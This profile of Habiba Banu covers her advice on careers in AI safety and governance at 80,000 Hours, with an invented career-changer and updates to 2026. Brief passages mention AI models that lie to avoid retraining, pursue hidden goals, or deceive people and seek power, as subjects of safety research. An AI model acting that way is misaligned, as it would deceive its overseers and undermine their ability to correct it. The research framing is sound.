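# Habiba Banu on careers in AI safety and AI governance

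## Who Habiba Banu is and where her advice is recorded

Habiba Banu is a charity founder and former careers adviser. From 2020 to 2023 she worked at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people find careers where they can do a lot of good. She held more than 800 one-to-one calls there with people deciding what to do next. She now runs Spiro, a charity that works to prevent tuberculosis in Pakistan. Until about 2023 she went by Habiba Islam, and nearly all her public remarks on careers appeared under that name.

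80,000 Hours is named for the number of hours in a typical career, and its research and advice are free. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Many people in the movement prioritize existential risks, the risks of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future, and consider advanced AI one of the most likely causes. The two broad ways to work on this problem are technical AI safety and AI governance. Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended and not cause serious harm. AI governance is work on the laws, policies, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI.

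Banu's advice reached people entering these fields mostly because she gave it through 80,000 Hours. The organisation was the largest single source of people joining effective altruism, according to a survey of the movement that it cited in *Open position*, an advertisement for new advisers from about 2022. Banu told the 80,000 Hours podcast that its advisers knew most about careers that reduce existential risk, and that she could do less for people drawn to other areas. Someone with a half-formed interest in AI safety was therefore close to the kind of caller she could help most.

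### Working life

Banu studied politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford. In 2011, while at university, she came across Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. Giving What We Can's *Habiba Banu* records that she signed its 10% Pledge and its Further Pledge, a promise to give away everything above a set allowance. She later qualified as a barrister, then spent four years as a management consultant at PwC, specialising in operations for government and non-profit clients.

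Her next job, as senior administrator at two Oxford research centres, brought her close to AI research for the first time. At the Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues studied existential risks, including AI. The Global Priorities Institute worked on questions in philosophy and economics about how to do the most good. She has never worked as an AI researcher. In the second half of the 80,000 Hours interview, she said that she had not considered graduate school as a student and had not even written an undergraduate dissertation. She learned what she knew about technical careers from the people around her and the people she advised, so she recommends such careers without first-hand experience of them.

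She joined 80,000 Hours in the first half of 2020 or shortly after. Luca Righetti, who later interviewed her for a podcast, dated his first advising call with her to 16 July of that year. The organisation had recently merged its advising and headhunting teams. The new team's leads, Niel and Michelle, explained the merger in a post that lists her as a team member. Her job still included some headhunting, in the form of what she called "mini hunts". An organisation would tell her about an important vacancy, and she would search the team's database, ask colleagues for names and send over a shortlist. Sometimes she wrote to the candidates and urged them to apply.

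Alongside the job, she took on several voluntary roles. She advised the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation that looks for the legal questions that matter most for the long-term future, and declared this conflict of interest when she praised the project on the podcast. She sat on the board of Magnify Mentoring, a mentorship network for people interested in effective altruism, particularly women, non-binary people and trans people. She is also a trustee of Giving What We Can's UK charity.

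She announced her departure shortly before the summer of 2023 in *Habiba's Shortform*, her thread of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. She had stopped taking advising calls some months earlier. She gave three reasons for leaving. She wanted to try being a founder. After what she called "EA crises", she was also less sure of the value of building the effective altruism community and wanted work that helped people more directly. Finally, over the previous year she had become "relatively less convinced" of existential risk (x-risk) from AI. Her doubts centred on the scenario in which AI systems with their own goals understand their situation, deceive people and seek power. She found some of the published counterarguments fairly convincing and was uneasy about the quality of reasoning in the debate. She was still worried about "a whole host of non-x-risk dangers from advanced AI".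 All her recorded advice on AI careers predates this post, and most of it predates the year in which she says her views changed.

That summer she entered the incubator programme of Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains founders and gives them researched ideas for new charities. In November 2023 she and Roxanne Heston, who had worked on AI policy in the US government, started Spiro. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Spiro*, the charity's field teams visit the households of people with tuberculosis, screen the family and offer preventive medicine, with a strong focus on children under five. Banu is its chief executive in 2026. By the middle of that year it had reached more than 5,900 people with preventive medicine, over half of them under five.

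### What an advising call involved

To apply for a call, people filled out a form explaining what they meant by "positive impact" and roughly ranking the world's problems. The advisers read every application and chose the people they thought they could help. They often sent the others reading material or put them in touch with someone better placed to help. 80,000 Hours invited both undergraduates and experienced professionals, provided they took an analytical approach to doing good. It reported in *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022) that it spoke to about half of applicants.

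Banu scheduled 30 minutes for each call but kept the full hour free in case it ran over. Most people came to talk about jobs, so she asked at the start if they could spend part of the call on cause prioritisation, which means comparing the world's problems to decide which to work on. They then discussed the options the person already had in mind, some they had not thought of, and next steps such as a vacancy to apply for or a source of funding. Callers who hoped to hear which option was best usually did not get an answer. Michelle Hutchinson, a colleague who had been advising for longer and appeared with Banu on the podcast, called this the biggest thing people wanted that the team could not give.

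Much of Banu's help came after the call. She introduced people to experts and hiring managers, and said in Hear This Idea's *Habiba Islam on Planning a High-Impact Career and Ambitious Altruism* that these connections were often what lasted. Righetti, one of the podcast's two hosts, came to her with ideas that ranged from academic research to standing for political office. For about a month after their call, he spoke for an hour almost every week with someone in one of those fields. Banu also checked on people by email over the following months, and the replies were not always what she expected. She reacted with "Good for you" and "Have fun" when one person had gone off to find bliss through something like meditation.

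By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, Banu had held about 390 calls that year, which the host, Rob Wiblin, worked out to be two or two and a half per working day. She did them in intense weeks and took other weeks off from calls to recover. The whole team made over 830 calls in 2021, the most in any of the organisation's ten years, and Banu's calls before the interview made up nearly half of that total. The team's target for 2022 was over 1,200. In a later review, 80,000 Hours reported three times as many calls in 2022 as in 2020, but did not say in the summary whether the team had met the target.

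80,000 Hours received more than 2,000 applications in 2021, far more than the 830 calls. Those calls would cover about 40 per cent of applicants, or fewer if anyone had a second call, which does not quite match the claim to have spoken to half of them. On either figure, at least half of that year's applicants did not speak to an adviser, and those who did were a selected group.

The service has changed since she left it. 80,000 Hours now advertises it under the heading *Talk through what's happening in AI* and looks for people who can make a big difference soon, which often means at least five years of work experience. Others can use an AI adviser without applying. In its 2026 advertisement for the human adviser job, also called *Open position*, the organisation asks for people who would enjoy 10 to 12 serious conversations a week, about as many as Banu averaged in 2021.

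### The public record

Banu's advising calls are private, so the public record of her advice consists of podcasts, conference talks and a few posts. In one talk, at the EA Global conference in London, she discussed what she found useful in a framework for choosing careers by the writer and grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, and her reservations about it, according to a screening notice posted by EA Philly, the effective altruism group in Philadelphia. The notice misstates her employer as the Centre for Effective Altruism, but the biography further down the same page is correct. In the other talk, the 47-minute *Aim High, Do Good*, she argues for ambition in a career spent helping others, with some attention to limiting the downside. She posts on the Forum as Habiba. Two of her posts from these years publicise the advising service, and a third, which is not about careers, replies to Bostrom's apology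 for an old email.

| Date | Item | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "Career Strategies & Building Aptitudes", talk | EA Global: London |
| 14 December 2021 | "80,000 Hours wants to talk to more people than ever", post | Effective Altruism Forum |
| February 2022 | Interview with Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti | Hear This Idea, episode 42 |
| By March 2022 | Reading of Benjamin Todd's article "Be more ambitious" | 80k After Hours |
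| 9 March 2022 | Interview with Rob Wiblin, alongside Michelle Hutchinson, first half | 80,000 Hours Podcast, episode 122 |
| March 2022 | The same interview, second half | 80k After Hours |
| 18 March 2022 | "Podcasts with 80k advisors on career planning and how advising can help", post | Effective Altruism Forum |
| 2022 (audio released 24 December) | "Aim High, Do Good", talk | EAGxOxford |
| 12 January 2023 | "A personal response to Nick Bostrom's 'Apology for an Old Email'", post | Effective Altruism Forum |
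| 2023 | Notice that she was leaving 80,000 Hours | Effective Altruism Forum |

The podcasts are the main sources for her advice. 80,000 Hours (2022) released episode 122 in March, but Wiblin recorded it in 2021, since Hutchinson mentions that Matt Reardon, whom the team hired that year, is about to join. So when Banu describes what is new in AI safety "this year", she means 2021. The Hear This Idea interview is slightly later, since she gives the 2021 call total as last year's. Both came out well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

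Wiblin was head of research at 80,000 Hours and Banu's colleague, and Righetti had been her advisee. None of the interviewers was hostile to her or very distant from her. Wiblin presses her on whether advising works, saying it is only fair to treat his own organisation as he would a guest's, but nobody argues with her at length about AI.

Hutchinson speaks at least as much as Banu in both halves of the Wiblin interview, and the two often pick up each other's points, so it is easy to credit one with the other's view. For example, Hutchinson makes the case for working in government, which matters to anyone considering AI policy.

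"Be more ambitious" is also easy to misattribute to Banu, because Wiblin told listeners they could find a reading of it "by Habiba". She read the article aloud, but Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote it, as the reading list from Hear This Idea shows. Banu clearly agreed with much of it. She recommended it to listeners, and her Oxford talk was billed as giving a "rational case for being ambitious", which is close to Todd's subtitle.

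## How she advises people to plan a career

Banu advises people to work out what they mean by doing good, rank the world's problems, list careers that could help with the biggest ones, pick the few that suit them and test those in small ways before committing. The steps mostly follow 80,000 Hours' planning course, which she said built on advice the organisation had given for a long time. She adds emphasis and explanation. An invented person, Ines, can show how the steps work. She is 29, has spent four years as a management consultant and has started reading about AI in the evenings.

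### From "impact" to a first test

Ines's first difficulty is finding the time. Banu remembered that as a consultant she had no headspace for big questions, "let alone job applications". She told 80,000 Hours that she suggested people in such jobs take some leave to think, or set goals with friends. Ines follows the first suggestion and books three days off.

Banu begins by writing down what she means by a positive impact, which she found clarifying even though she had studied moral philosophy. She told Hear This Idea that a good result is a few sentences of best guesses, with bullet points for whatever is most uncertain. Naming a cause is too vague, because two people who want to stop climate change might reasonably choose different work if one values nature for its own sake and the other is concerned that droughts and floods hurt people. Ines writes that she wants fewer people to suffer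 or die early, wherever they live, and lists how much weight to give people who are not yet born under "uncertain".

Next, Banu suggests taking a shortlist of problems, such as 80,000 Hours' problem profiles or the UN Sustainable Development Goals, and ranking them by how many people or animals each affects and how few people already work on it. On calls she sometimes gave the illustration that climate change gets about a tenth of what the US spends on welfare, and pandemic prevention gets a tenth of what climate change does. She rarely sent anyone to philosophy papers. She called the ranking a "broad brush" step, since some ways of working on a problem do far more good than others. Ines ranks AI first, pandemics second and global poverty third, without much confidence in the order.

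Banu puts the problem before the skills because most people do it the other way round. They look at what they did most recently and ask which jobs it qualifies them for. For Ines, that means another consultancy. She might never think of earning to give (taking a high-paying job to fund other people's work) or running operations for a research group, though both could serve almost any cause. Banu also knew many people with impactful careers unrelated to their degrees. She emphasized the problem partly to counter other careers advice, much of which she thought dealt only with finding something you love.

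The drawback is that ranking problems is the hardest step, and a beginner will lean heavily on somebody else's list. A person who starts from 80,000 Hours' list will probably choose a problem from it. Banu named other lists and said her own views were still developing, but a short call with an adviser who knows more about existential risk than about other problems is not a neutral way to rank them.

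With AI at the top, Ines asks what is holding back progress and which kinds of work would help. Her long list has policy, operations, technical research and earning to give. Only now does she consider personal fit, which Banu thinks is one of the most decisive factors at this stage. A career lasts decades, and people do their best work when they are excited to get up in the morning, "at least most of the days". Fit is hard to judge early on, because someone can hate an internship for reasons that have little to do with the work, such as the particular role or a pandemic. Banu suggests reviewing which tasks gave you energy over the past month and asking people who know you well about your strengths. Ines notices that she loved writing a long report on regulation and dreaded pitching to clients. She has never programmed and doesn't want to start, so she keeps policy and operations.

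She tests these guesses in steps, starting with those that take the least time and effort. Banu called this a "ladder of cheap tests" in the second half of the interview with 80,000 Hours, and defended it as useful generic advice when Wiblin raised the philosopher Agnes Callard's criticism of advice-giving. The order below is Banu's, but the details are invented.

| Test | What Ines does | Cost | What she learns |
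|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reads about AI policy and about operations work | Two weekends | Policy interests her more |
| Conversations | Talks to four people in policy jobs | A few hours | Two of them have jobs she would like |
| Short trial | Writes a policy brief and posts it online | Two weeks of leave | She enjoys it, and readers find two mistakes |
| Internship | Joins a think tank | Three months | Her manager thinks she is good at it |
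| Job | Takes a junior policy post | A year or more | Whether she can do it well for a long time |

People should discover a bad guess in the early tests, near the top of the table. If the reading bores Ines, she has lost two weekends, whereas a master's degree would have taken a year or more. (Banu also didn't want the price of a degree to put people off, and urged them to apply for the funding that philanthropists offer to career changers.) The early tests are much better for measuring interest than ability, though. A weekend is too short to try something "quite wholeheartedly", as Banu wanted people to do before drawing strong conclusions.

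A useful plan identifies the main uncertainties, how to reduce them and a few next steps. It also has a Plan B, and a Plan Z to fall back on if everything else fails. Ines's Plan Z is to return to consulting, and she has no timetable for the next forty years, which Banu would not want her to have.

### Exploring, building skills and using them

Banu distinguished three overlapping priorities in a career: exploring, building skills and using them to do good. The balance between them changes with age. She advised people to spend the first few years trying different things. She said students should choose a subject they would enjoy and do well in, then use the holidays for internships. She wished she had tried research that way herself. She also wanted students to value their time more than she had as an undergraduate, when she once walked for 20 or 30 minutes to find a cash machine and avoid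 a 50p card charge.

In the skills phase, people build career capital, which is the skills, credentials, connections and savings that make them more useful later. Banu had gained general career capital from consulting, and she thought other people could possibly "do better than I did" by choosing something more targeted, such as expertise in the economics of AI. By her reasoning, two years spent learning how AI regulation works would help Ines more than two more years of consulting. But if an outstanding job turns up early, one that does good and teaches Ines something, she should take it.

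Banu advises people to choose a speciality as one member of a group, even though the fear of choosing wrong naturally makes them want to keep every option open. If the world needs professors of biosecurity policy, some people have to start on that path early, and "we can't all be kicking the can down the road." A group can also spread its risk across careers while each member specialises. Two people will probably achieve more if one does charity work and the other earns to give than if each does a bit of both.

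This argument depends on whether the group actually divides up the work, and on what happens to the people whose speciality turns out to be useless. Ines has only one career and can't spread it across several specialities. Banu wanted the community to value people for choices that were reasonable when they made them, which would protect their standing more than their income. She also agreed with Righetti that people can change direction later than they expect, so any single decision is only a small change of course.

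Exploring for years is in some tension with specialising early. Banu's solution was to do as much of the exploring as possible at university or in the first few years of work. She advised people to ask what could most change their mind about which direction to take, and to find that out first.

Banu's own method starts from problems. In 2021 she also gave a talk on Karnofsky's framework, which concentrates instead on skills, or "aptitudes" as he calls them.

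### Her reasons for caring about existential risk

Ines still has to decide how much future people count. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its defenders usually argue from consequences, saying that the future could contain vastly more people than the present, so protecting it could do enormous good. Banu accepts much of this, and adds that the argument doesn't depend on caring only about welfare, since most of the knowledge and beauty that will ever exist is probably in the future too. But she has never committed to a single moral theory. She also cares about justice and about being a good person, and was reassured that these values led her to focus on existential risk as well.

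Her argument from justice is that future people depend completely on decisions in which they have no say. She saw concern for them as a possible next step in the tradition of women's rights and LGBT rights. She also drew on *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book about existential risk, which argues that humanity may have to atone for its past injustices and can do so only if it survives. Another of his arguments, about virtue, appealed to her strongly. She wanted humanity to be wise, kind and prudent for much the same reason that she wanted to be a good person.

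The appeal to people without a say is strongest as a reason to prevent futures in which people live badly. It is a reason to prevent extinction only if missing out on life is bad for the person who never exists. Banu told Spencer Greenberg on his podcast, Clearer Thinking, that this idea felt incoherent to her, because there is no "them" to be worse off (*Ambition and expected value at extremes*, 2022). She still thought a world with more happy people was better, so she regarded extinction as a terrible outcome, but she felt less obligation to possible people than Hutchinson did.

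She also felt pulled the other way, towards helping the worst off. If life keeps improving, some of the worst-off people she could ever help are alive today, which counts against some work to prevent extinction. Part of her reply was that the poor would suffer in a catastrophe they had done nothing to cause. People already say this about climate change, and she thought it applied just as well to AI. A textile worker in Bangladesh has no part in creating misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) but might suffer from it anyway. She said the same of a subsistence farmer in Kenya and dangerous virus research.

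The example shows that an AI catastrophe would be unjust as well as destructive. But Ines can't use it to decide what to do with her one career, because the same textile worker may also need medicine that exists now. Banu's later move to a tuberculosis charity fits the pull she described here.

She did not try to argue callers into or out of a moral view. Some accepted longtermism in the abstract but worried that it would never motivate them day to day. She thought most of them worried too much, because few jobs involve meeting the people they help, and deadlines, projects and colleagues keep most people going. She had liked consulting and worked hard at it, though it had nothing to do with her deepest values.

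### Ambition, and where it should stop

Banu knew that ambition could sound "icky" to altruists, and had some aversion to it herself. Her case for it rested on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In private life, a second million pounds improves things much less than the first, so it makes sense to be cautious. The benefits of helping other people don't level off so quickly, so a long shot can be worth more than a safe bet. She therefore told people ranking their options to pay a lot of attention to the best realistic outcome of each.

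Suppose Ines has three offers. The figures are illustrative, in made-up units of good done, and any remaining probability goes to an outcome worth nothing.

| Option | If it goes well | If it goes badly | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe job | 90% chance of +10 | No effect | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Bold project, harmless if it fails | 10% chance of +200 | No effect | 0.1 × 200 = 20 |
| Bold project, dangerous if it fails | 10% chance of +400 | 5% chance of −300 | 40 − 15 = 25 |

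The harmless bold project has a higher expected value than the safe job, although it fails nine times out of ten. The dangerous project's expected value is higher still, but Banu would probably rule it out. She told Hear This Idea that people should very likely exclude anything that would make the world a lot worse if it went wrong. One reason to follow her advice is that Ines has only guessed the 5% chance of disaster. If the true chance is 10%, the project's expected value falls from 25 to 10. The advice is hard to apply because, as Banu admitted, few projects have only good outcomes, especially in work on catastrophic risks, where it is hard to know which developments would help.

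She wanted people to limit the damage to themselves too. She advised them to build skills they could use elsewhere, keep a backup plan and look after their mental health, and she told callers who were struggling to put their mental health first. Benjamin Todd's *Be more ambitious* likewise recommends limiting the downsides before aiming high. Todd adds that long shots face less competition because most people avoid risk, and that trying one gives you the chance to be pleasantly surprised.

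Greenberg asked Banu how likely a goal should be to succeed. He usually recommends goals with a 10 to 50% chance of success. Banu found that reasonable but said it depended on what counts as success. Someone could have a decent chance of a result they would be happy with and a much smaller chance of an extraordinary one that might account for most of the expected value. She was also more comfortable with long odds when many people were taking them. If a thousand people each take an independent one-in-a-thousand chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%. She did not always follow expected value, though. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to cause an astronomical amount of suffering unless you hand over your wallet, and the threatened harm is so large that even a minuscule probability seems to justify complying. Banu would keep the wallet,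 and she suggested ignoring probabilities below some floor, though she admitted that the floor would be almost arbitrary.

Her 2022 talk, *Aim High, Do Good*, covered similar topics and, according to its listing, also "what to do if this all seems a bit intense".

Much of her evidence for being ambitious came from effective altruism's recent successes. In the Hear This Idea interview, released in February 2022, she cited the billions of dollars that the foundation Open Philanthropy had committed, and Boris Johnson quoting Ord at the UN. She also cited Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made billions in cryptocurrency through earning to give, and said that other people who seriously tried might become billionaires too. Hutchinson discussed Bankman-Fried at more length in the Wiblin interview, describing his path as a high-risk choice that by then looked excellent. In September 2022, without naming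 anyone, Banu told Clearer Thinking that the "extraordinarily successful" people in the movement were a reason to take bigger bets.

Seven weeks later Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed, and a jury has since convicted him of fraud. 80,000 Hours added a note to its transcript on 17 November 2022, saying that it had held him up as a positive example and that "to say the least, we no longer endorse that". In May 2023 it published a post on how it had updated its advice after the collapse.

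The FTX affair weakens Banu's argument. She had generalised from a handful of winners, and one of them was a fraud. Her rule about harmful projects also protects people only from harm they can foresee. FTX was risking its customers' money, but to outsiders it looked like the harmless bold project in the table, one that risked only its founder's career.

### Exploring when time may be short

Banu recommended a few years of exploration while telling callers that the median forecast for transformative AI was 2050. The date came from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecast surprised some callers in 2021. AI has since advanced much faster than most people expected, and many forecasts are now for well before 2050.

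This means that exploring takes up a larger share of the time left. In 2021, three years of it took about a tenth of the time until 2050. If Ines, at the end of 2026, thinks transformative AI will arrive around 2032, three years is half the time she has. This weakens the case for slow routes most. Banu's example of the biosecurity professor who starts early assumes decades in which to use the expertise, as does her remark that people have to commit to a path "for many decades".

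The advice to run quick tests remains more useful. Reading, conversations and a two-week trial take Ines a couple of months at most, and they matter more if she has time for only one serious attempt. She could then skip the internship and apply straight away for jobs that let her contribute while she learns. Banu's scheme allows for this because people can pursue the three priorities at the same time, and she wanted plans flexible enough to adapt as the world changed. A plan with several years of sampling followed by several more of training no longer fits.

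80,000 Hours has made a similar shift in whom it advises. With only four years of work experience, Ines might get its AI adviser instead of a human one.

Ines also shouldn't plan only for transformative AI arriving in 2032. If it takes until 2050, a rushed choice could leave her with narrow skills and two decades of work ahead of her. Banu's advice to keep a fallback would be most useful then, and following it requires little more of Ines than staying in touch with her old firm.

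## What she said about entering AI safety and governance

Banu's most specific advice about AI safety was for people who, unlike Ines, already write software for a living. In 2021 Wiblin asked her and Hutchinson which gaps in effective altruism they were excited to fill, and Banu named engineers first. Many new AI safety projects had started that year, and they often needed "really solid engineers". She told 80,000 Hours that people hadn't realised how much good the job could do. Software engineers interested in safety often thought of going into research and assumed they would need a PhD. She wanted more of them to consider research engineering in machine learning instead.

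### The research engineering route

A research engineer builds and runs a research team's experiments. Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model will lie to avoid retraining. The research lead decides that the question is worth asking and defines what counts as a lie. The engineer writes the code that runs the model through thousands of test conversations, trains altered versions for comparison, and finds out whether a surprising result comes from the model or a bug. 80,000 Hours' guide to the field, *AI safety technical research*, describes the two roles roughly as follows.

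| | Research engineer | Research lead |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Carries out the research, with a lot of programming | Proposes projects, manages the team and sets its direction |
| Most important skills | Programming and software engineering | Theory, and judgement about which research is worth doing |
| PhD | Not always necessary | The vast majority have one |
| Sign of a good fit | Can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours | Could get into a top machine learning PhD programme |

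A good software engineer already has most of what the first column requires. A PhD mainly trains people for the second, and Banu pointed out that research is "quite a different skill set" from software engineering. According to the guide, applicants to a top-20 machine learning PhD programme probably need to be first author of a workshop paper and third author of a paper at a major conference. Those papers could take an engineer a year or more before the PhD began. A hiring manager at the AI company Anthropic, however, wanted to immediately interview anyone who could add a complex feature to a major machine learning library in a few weeks. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, says PhDs are a less efficient use of time than undergraduate or master's degrees, and suggests that it is sometimes worth starting one without finishing it.

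Banu wasn't arguing against PhDs in general. 80,000 Hours thinks research leads probably do more good than the people who carry out their projects, and many other technical jobs require a PhD too. Her advice also doesn't cover theoretical safety research, which involves proving theorems about how future systems might behave. Few organisations outside universities hire for that. Research engineering is the quicker way in for someone who programs well, but an engineer who wants to choose the research questions may still need a PhD.

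### Neel's internships

Banu gave Neel as an example of someone who took this route. She didn't give his surname, but the career she described is that of Neel Nanda, now known for his work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. After graduating, he did a research engineering internship at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. He explored AI safety at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, and at the Future of Humanity Institute. He also interned at Jane Street, a trading firm, to try out earning to give. He then compared the options and joined Anthropic, which Banu called "one of the most exciting new projects in the AI safety space".

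The internships let him compare a company with academic research groups, and safety work with finance, before he committed to any of them. In several years of a PhD, he would have learned mostly about one.

Banu claimed little credit for the outcome and described her part as "debugging" his plan. By the time of their call, he was choosing between particular internships and had started a document setting out his considerations for other people to comment on. He came away thinking he had more flexibility than he had assumed, because he could move some dates and create other opportunities by contacting people he knew. Anyone with two competing offers could try the same.

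Neel's case is limited evidence for the engineering route. He was a recent graduate with offers from some of the world's most selective employers, while Banu's advice was for software engineers who wanted to change fields. He is a better example of her advice to explore.

Anthropic has also changed since Neel joined, from a new company to one of the three leading AI developers. In 2026 Wiblin urged staff at these companies to reconsider whether their jobs were still their best chance to do good, and argued that helping to make AI more capable looked worse than before (80,000 Hours, 2026). Banu had recommended engineering "within a safety team", which is narrower than recommending joining an AI company, but an engineer who follows her advice now still has to ask how the company will use the work.

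### Whether engineers are still scarce

AI now writes much of the code at the leading companies, so programming skill alone is probably less scarce than it was in 2021. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that the company's AI was improving twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was doing the work. 80,000 Hours still tells strong software engineers that they could apply for research jobs right away, but parts of its guide date from 2022 and 2023. DeepMind's test of reproducing a paper in a few hundred hours must be less useful to employers when applicants can give much of the task to a coding model.

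Somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running and notice when a plausible result is wrong, and those skills are closer to a research lead's than an engineer's. Banu's route was attractive because an engineer could be useful without much research judgement, but that is probably less true now.

Some kinds of engineer are still very scarce. Tom Milton runs Amodo Design, a British hardware lab that works on compute verification (checking what AI chips are used for). If the US and China agreed to stop training more powerful models, each would want proof that the other had stopped. Amodo's pilot system reruns a data centre's work on a separate server and checks that the agreed model accounts for all the network traffic. Without such tools, Milton expects that the only way to confirm a pause would be to shut data centres down entirely. He told 80,000 Hours that only about 50 engineers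 in the world work on the problem. The work has to start well before any agreement, because custom hardware takes a long time to design, test and manufacture, and both governments have to trust it. Banu's claim about engineers is easiest to defend today for specialists like these, whose work serves governance as much as technical safety.

### Jonas and the law of AI

Her main example in governance was Jonas, one of the first people she advised. She and Hutchinson spoke to him during her work trial at 80,000 Hours. He was doing a law PhD on AI regulation and already knew Bostrom's ideas about existential risk. They introduced him to people setting up the Legal Priorities Project, the research organisation that Banu later advised. She told Hear This Idea that he became a "fundamental part" of getting it started. By the time of the Wiblin interview, he was a policy intern at DeepMind.

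Jonas's surname was then Schuett and is now Freund. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has published profiles of him under both names. The earlier profile mentions the DeepMind internship, his part in founding the legal organisation and a law PhD in progress at Goethe University Frankfurt. According to the current one, *Jonas Freund*, he has finished the PhD, leads GovAI's risk management team and regularly advises AI companies and governments. An OECD profile, *Jonas Schuett*, adds that he was an expert adviser on AI at the UK Cabinet Office.

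The founders of the project he helped to start looked at legal questions from pandemic preparedness to the design of institutions, and concluded that AI was the most important. They renamed it the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, and Freund sits on its board. *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, by LawAI, describes teams working on US policy, EU law and more speculative legal ideas. LawAI's research fellowships are now also a way into the field, and former fellows work at the EU AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and leading AI companies.

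It is hard to tell how much the introduction mattered. LawAI says it originated at Harvard Law School in 2019 and names Freund among those who helped launch it, but Banu did not join 80,000 Hours until 2020. Her account fits these dates if the call took place while the founders were still getting organised. Freund might also have met them without her, since few lawyers were working on AI regulation and he already knew the ideas that interested them.

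Freund's case is better evidence for her view that specialists should start early. He was studying AI regulation years before most governments had any, so he had the expertise and contacts when they began to want advice on it. His PhD was part of that preparation, though a PhD might have been a detour for a software engineer.

### Consultants, officials and politicians

Banu particularly enjoyed advising consultants and others in the private sector because she had been one of them. She thought that those with few contacts in effective altruism often didn't realise how many useful skills they had. She suggested that they consider moving into policy or operations, the two options Ines kept.

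80,000 Hours' 2026 advice on US national security work, where officials make some of the most consequential decisions about AI, supports her. It says that many of these jobs need less technical skill than people expect, and that clear writing, social skills and the ability to brief busy people often matter more. A consultant practises all of these. But most US government roles require citizenship, so Ines may be ineligible however well she writes. Many also need a security clearance, and entry is slow. 80,000 Hours also warns of a serious risk of doing harm, for example by lending legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI.

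Banu also encouraged people to aim much higher. On Hear This Idea, she said that someone who wanted to change policy might, for example, become an elected official or work in Number 10 or the White House. She did not explain how to reach these positions.

Hutchinson, rather than Banu, made the main case for government work in the Wiblin interview. She said that people who want to do good are drawn to organisations with a specific mission, because following a mission is easier than finding a way to be useful in a huge bureaucracy. But governments do much of the world's work, so protecting the future requires people inside them. Her examples were the UK civil service and the UN. Hutchinson's advice is easier to act on than Banu's suggestion, since an ordinary civil service job is much more realistic than one in Number 10.

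Governments now pay far more attention to AI than they did in 2021, but that hasn't necessarily created many jobs. According to 80,000 Hours, the US government's main AI agency has a budget of about $15 million a year, which is too little to pay for a large staff. If transformative AI is close, a junior post in the right office now may be worth more than a senior one reached after twenty years.

### People to start things, and people to run them

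Freund's story led Banu to mention another gap. She wanted more research organisations within academic disciplines. Philosophy and economics had the Global Priorities Institute and law had the Legal Priorities Project, but she didn't say which discipline should be next.

Hutchinson was the first in the interview to say that such organisations need founders. She said more philanthropists had become interested in these problems, but too few people could work out what needed to happen and do it. Wiblin wondered if too many people were keen to start projects without realising how hard it would be. Banu wasn't worried, because in her experience people in effective altruism were more likely to hesitate, and she thought many would welcome a push to start a project. Hutchinson, though, worried that founding something had come to seem cool, and would rather people joined forces than scattered into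 separate projects.

This gap has the strongest support in 2026 of all those the two of them named. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), told 80,000 Hours that "most of the institutions that need to exist don't exist". He wants new organisations to evaluate the most advanced models independently, investigate accidents and verify companies' safety claims. Others would specialise, for instance in testing whether AI systems pursue hidden goals. He says many of these projects could attract substantial funding but lack people willing to build them, which is close to what Hutchinson said five years earlier. Muehlhauser is well placed to know which proposals never arrive, though a founder he had turned down might describe the shortage differently.

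Like Banu, current advisers at 80,000 Hours see a shortage of founders. They also see a shortage of grantmakers, technical research leads, and people who can start policy projects or put policies into practice. Unlike Banu, they don't list research engineers as a separate group, although much of the policy work they list is technical.

Operations staff are still in demand. Banu suggested junior operations roles to recent graduates, including as a personal assistant to someone doing very important work. She thought people had some freedom at that age to do something unusual before settling into a more formal career. An assistant who saves a research lead ten hours a week frees that time for work that few other people can do.

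When asked about new paths, Banu mentioned patient philanthropy, which means investing money now to give more later, but only as something interesting to explore. This suggestion has aged badly, because it makes much less sense for people worried about AI if the next few years are the most important.

### Getting hired

Banu told Hear This Idea that many listeners might be able to get an entry-level role at a very effective non-profit or an AI safety company, and be the best person for it. She also told 80,000 Hours that some qualified doctors had gone into AI safety research. But competition could already be severe. Hutchinson said 600 people had applied for a job her sister got, though she didn't say in what field. Wiblin said organisations remember strong runners-up and sometimes create jobs for them.

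The 80,000 Hours guide now says that technical safety jobs can be "very hard to get" because there is a shortage of managers. This explains how a field can need more people and still turn good ones away. A team with two managers who can each supervise four engineers is full at eight engineers, even if it has money for more and a hundred good applicants. A third manager would make room for four more. 80,000 Hours estimated that in 2022 only about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI, so the field had few experienced people to promote.

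The guide says that newcomers may need several years to build up their skills, though exceptionally talented people have moved from other quantitative fields in less than one. The organisation's advisers are more encouraging, and suggest that efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can make the change within three months. They recommend publishing work early, because employers want evidence that someone understands the field and can work without much supervision, and many applicants who have these qualities can't demonstrate them. The policy brief Ines posted online is therefore evidence for employers as well as a test of her own interest, particularly if she corrects the two mistakes.

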